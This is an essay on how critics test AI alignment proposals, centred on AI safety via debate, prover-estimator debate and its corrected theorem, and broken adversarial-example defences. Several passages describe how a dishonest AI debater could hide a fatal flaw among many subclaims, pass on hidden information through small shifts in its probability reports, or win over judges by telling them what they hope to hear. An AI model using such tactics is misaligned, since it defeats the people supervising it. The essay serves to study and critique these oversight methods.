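In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to supervise AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers in short statements, and a person judges which one gave the most true and useful information. The debaters can break a large disagreement into smaller ones. For instance, an argument about whether a long program works might end with a dispute over which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can look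 up. In theory, the judge can reach the right verdict on extremely hard problems if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tried debate in 2020 with people as debaters and judges. They fixed several problems, such as debaters avoiding precise answers, but found one they could not fix. A dishonest debater can make a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

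Their simplest illustration comes from cryptography. Two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a very large number, has any prime factors apart from itself. The honest debater uses a quick test which shows that it does, without finding them. The dishonest debater chooses a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. Anyone who could always tell could narrow the range until they found a factor, and so break RSA.

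Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They were more worried by their experiments with physics questions, where the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. A debater can make such an argument by combining many supporting claims, each of which is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The dishonest debater can therefore be almost certain that at least one claim is false without knowing which.

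Their post includes this recipe, which could help a dishonest debater. But nobody relied on debate in 2020, and the trick had already come up in ordinary play. There was also little reason to warn the designers first, because Christiano had helped design debate, and Geoffrey Irving, another designer, had raised the general problem years earlier and commented on drafts of the post. Since so few people were involved, publishing the post openly was useful mainly for bringing in others.

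### A repair with a condition attached

Five years later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a repair that no longer asks the second debater to find the flaw. The first debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the second, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges directly. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimates are, but only if she has named the right direction.

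Alice gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself. Suppose one of her ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, so Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, which means Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about one.

But Bob might also cast doubt on a true argument by lowering many estimates slightly. To prevent this, Alice's argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

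probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ·ε

and the argument is more stable the smaller ρ is. The number of debates needed to catch a lie grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. The table shows what this means for five rounds of the same kind of argument.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies agree: 66 of 99 | 17 | about 4 | about 1,000 |
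| Most studies agree: 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | about 300 million |
| A proof that needs all of its 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 10 billion |

The repair also requires Alice to know the right answers to her subclaims. Bob needs roughly the same knowledge as Alice, so he might not be able to keep up with a stronger model. The people judging the last round must not all make the same mistake. The bound on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so 99 studies would be far too many to handle in one round.

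If Alice has no stable argument, she loses the debate even when she is right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats such cases as questions that debate leaves unanswered. This is safer than a wrong verdict, but debate would be of little use if it left most important questions unanswered.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a blog post about the new method, left open how often stable arguments exist. Beth Barnes replied in the comments that the technical work was impressive but did not solve the examples in the original objection. Irving broadly agreed and said that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Anyone considering the method could read this exchange.

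Open publication also exposed a mistake in the proof. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, according to the July 2026 version of the paper. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the original three authors.

In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the probability estimates with a simpler rule. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to debate further. If she falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies support her, picking one of those studies at random gives him about a one in four chance of catching a lie. This method works on every question, whereas the 2025 method worked only on average.

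Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it uses people's judgments only as answers to individual questions, with no information about how people reached those answers. This comes close to proving Barnes and Christiano's 2020 argument that debate could be trusted only when a random search would find the flaws.

### Defences that came with a test

Critics of alignment proposals get clearer results when a proposal claims to stop a specific kind of attack. Adversarial inputs are images or text altered to make an AI system fail, and researchers have published many defences against them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and a seventh partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they tried. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12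 newer defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although most of the designers had reported almost no successful attacks.

These totals don't give a failure rate for the whole field, because the later teams chose their targets. But the successful attacks were breaks in much the same sense as the attacks on NIST's candidates, since each designer had said what the defence would stop and the critics produced inputs it didn't stop.

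### What would settle an argument

Castryck and Decru settled whether SIKE was secure by recovering its keys. Critics can rarely refute an alignment proposal so conclusively, because few proposals are precise enough about what they guarantee, which systems they cover and what would count as failure.

The mathematical part of a proposal can fail as clearly as a cipher. The first prover-estimator theorem was wrong and has since been replaced. Testing whether the theorem describes real models and real judges is much harder. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play Alice and Bob, using questions about long passages of text. Training barely changed Alice's behaviour, and Bob's estimates did not reliably improve. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim she was defending.

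Guan and Hou say that this doesn't refute the method. They blame the failure on a mismatch between the theory and the way language models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. But they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and they never tested hidden flaws. A supporter of debate can therefore reasonably reply that the models were too weak to debate well, whereas a supporter of SIKE couldn't dismiss the attack on it by pointing to the attacker's limited computing power.

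*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) raises a different objection: a debater usually has several honest ways to win, and can choose among them to influence what the judge learns about something else. The paper studies an earlier version of debate, in which one side reports probabilities and wins if they are accurate enough. That side can shift each report slightly to pass on hidden information and still win. Each shift reveals little, but the total information can grow with every round.

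This objection is closer to the attack on SSH, which used something an earlier security proof had left out, than to a break in the cryptographic sense. Debate is meant to guarantee a correct verdict, and the verdict is still correct. The objection may matter a great deal to someone who wants to use debate, but it shows that the guarantee is too narrow, and no experiment can settle how much a method should guarantee.

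Another weakness of ELK's counterexamples is that they can't show how often a method would fail in practice, because a breaker only has to describe an AI that might exist, not build it. This is reasonable for a method that is supposed to work in every case, but a proposal that ARC has "broken" might still work on every system that anyone ever trains. A rare weakness in a cipher is a real danger because attackers will look for the worst case, whereas the danger in an AI system depends on whether training happens to produce the bad reporter.

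Proposals would be easier to test if their authors said in advance what result would count against them. Barnes wants experiments to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats some other method by a small margin. Jacob Pfau suggested under the same post that debaters could argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The judge would not see the proof, but the debaters would, and the experimenters could check every verdict against it. Such tests could give critics of debate a safe target and an agreed standard for success, as HAWK-256 did for critics of HAWK. As with HAWK-256, success on a small target would leave the full-size method uncertain.

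### When a proposal comes into use

NIST announces when it has chosen a standard, but a developer can start using an alignment method without telling anyone. Li and colleagues point out that large-scale training in mathematical reasoning has already used a method similar to debate, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This shows how easily a proposal can enter real training while researchers are still arguing about whether it works, though it doesn't show that anyone relies on debate for safety.

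A company can also train with a method without relying on it. If it can check the finished proofs in some other way, a flaw in debate does it little harm, just as the break of SIKE did little harm to AWS customers. Buhl and colleagues sketch how debate could become part of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to deploy. If a company released a model largely because of such an argument, its users would depend on debate, even if the method's inventors still called it a proposal.

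A critic who finds a flaw should consider who could exploit it. Sometimes it is a person with access to the product, so a critic who has found a jailbreak for a particular model should report it privately first. More often, the model could learn to exploit the flaw during training. It may do so without reading about the flaw, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that some debaters are likely to gradually start hiding flaws. In that case, keeping a general objection secret protects hardly anyone, and other developers may adopt the same method without knowing about the problem.

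A short private warning could still be useful. Correcting a training method doesn't correct the models a company has already trained with it, just as Infineon's new software didn't fix the keys its chips had already made. The company may need time to retest those models, restrict them or train replacements. Outsiders often can't tell who uses a method, so a critic could ask the few leading developers whether they rely on it and give them a week or two to reply. If one does, the critic could publish the general objection on schedule and withhold only the details that someone could use against that company's model.

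Critics have good reason to speak up before companies adopt a safety method. Irving said in 2025 that many organisations planned to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, and that people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". An AI debater could win over optimistic judges by telling them what they hope to hear. If nobody has found a method's flaw before companies adopt it, they may use the method to evaluate the research that was supposed to find the flaw.
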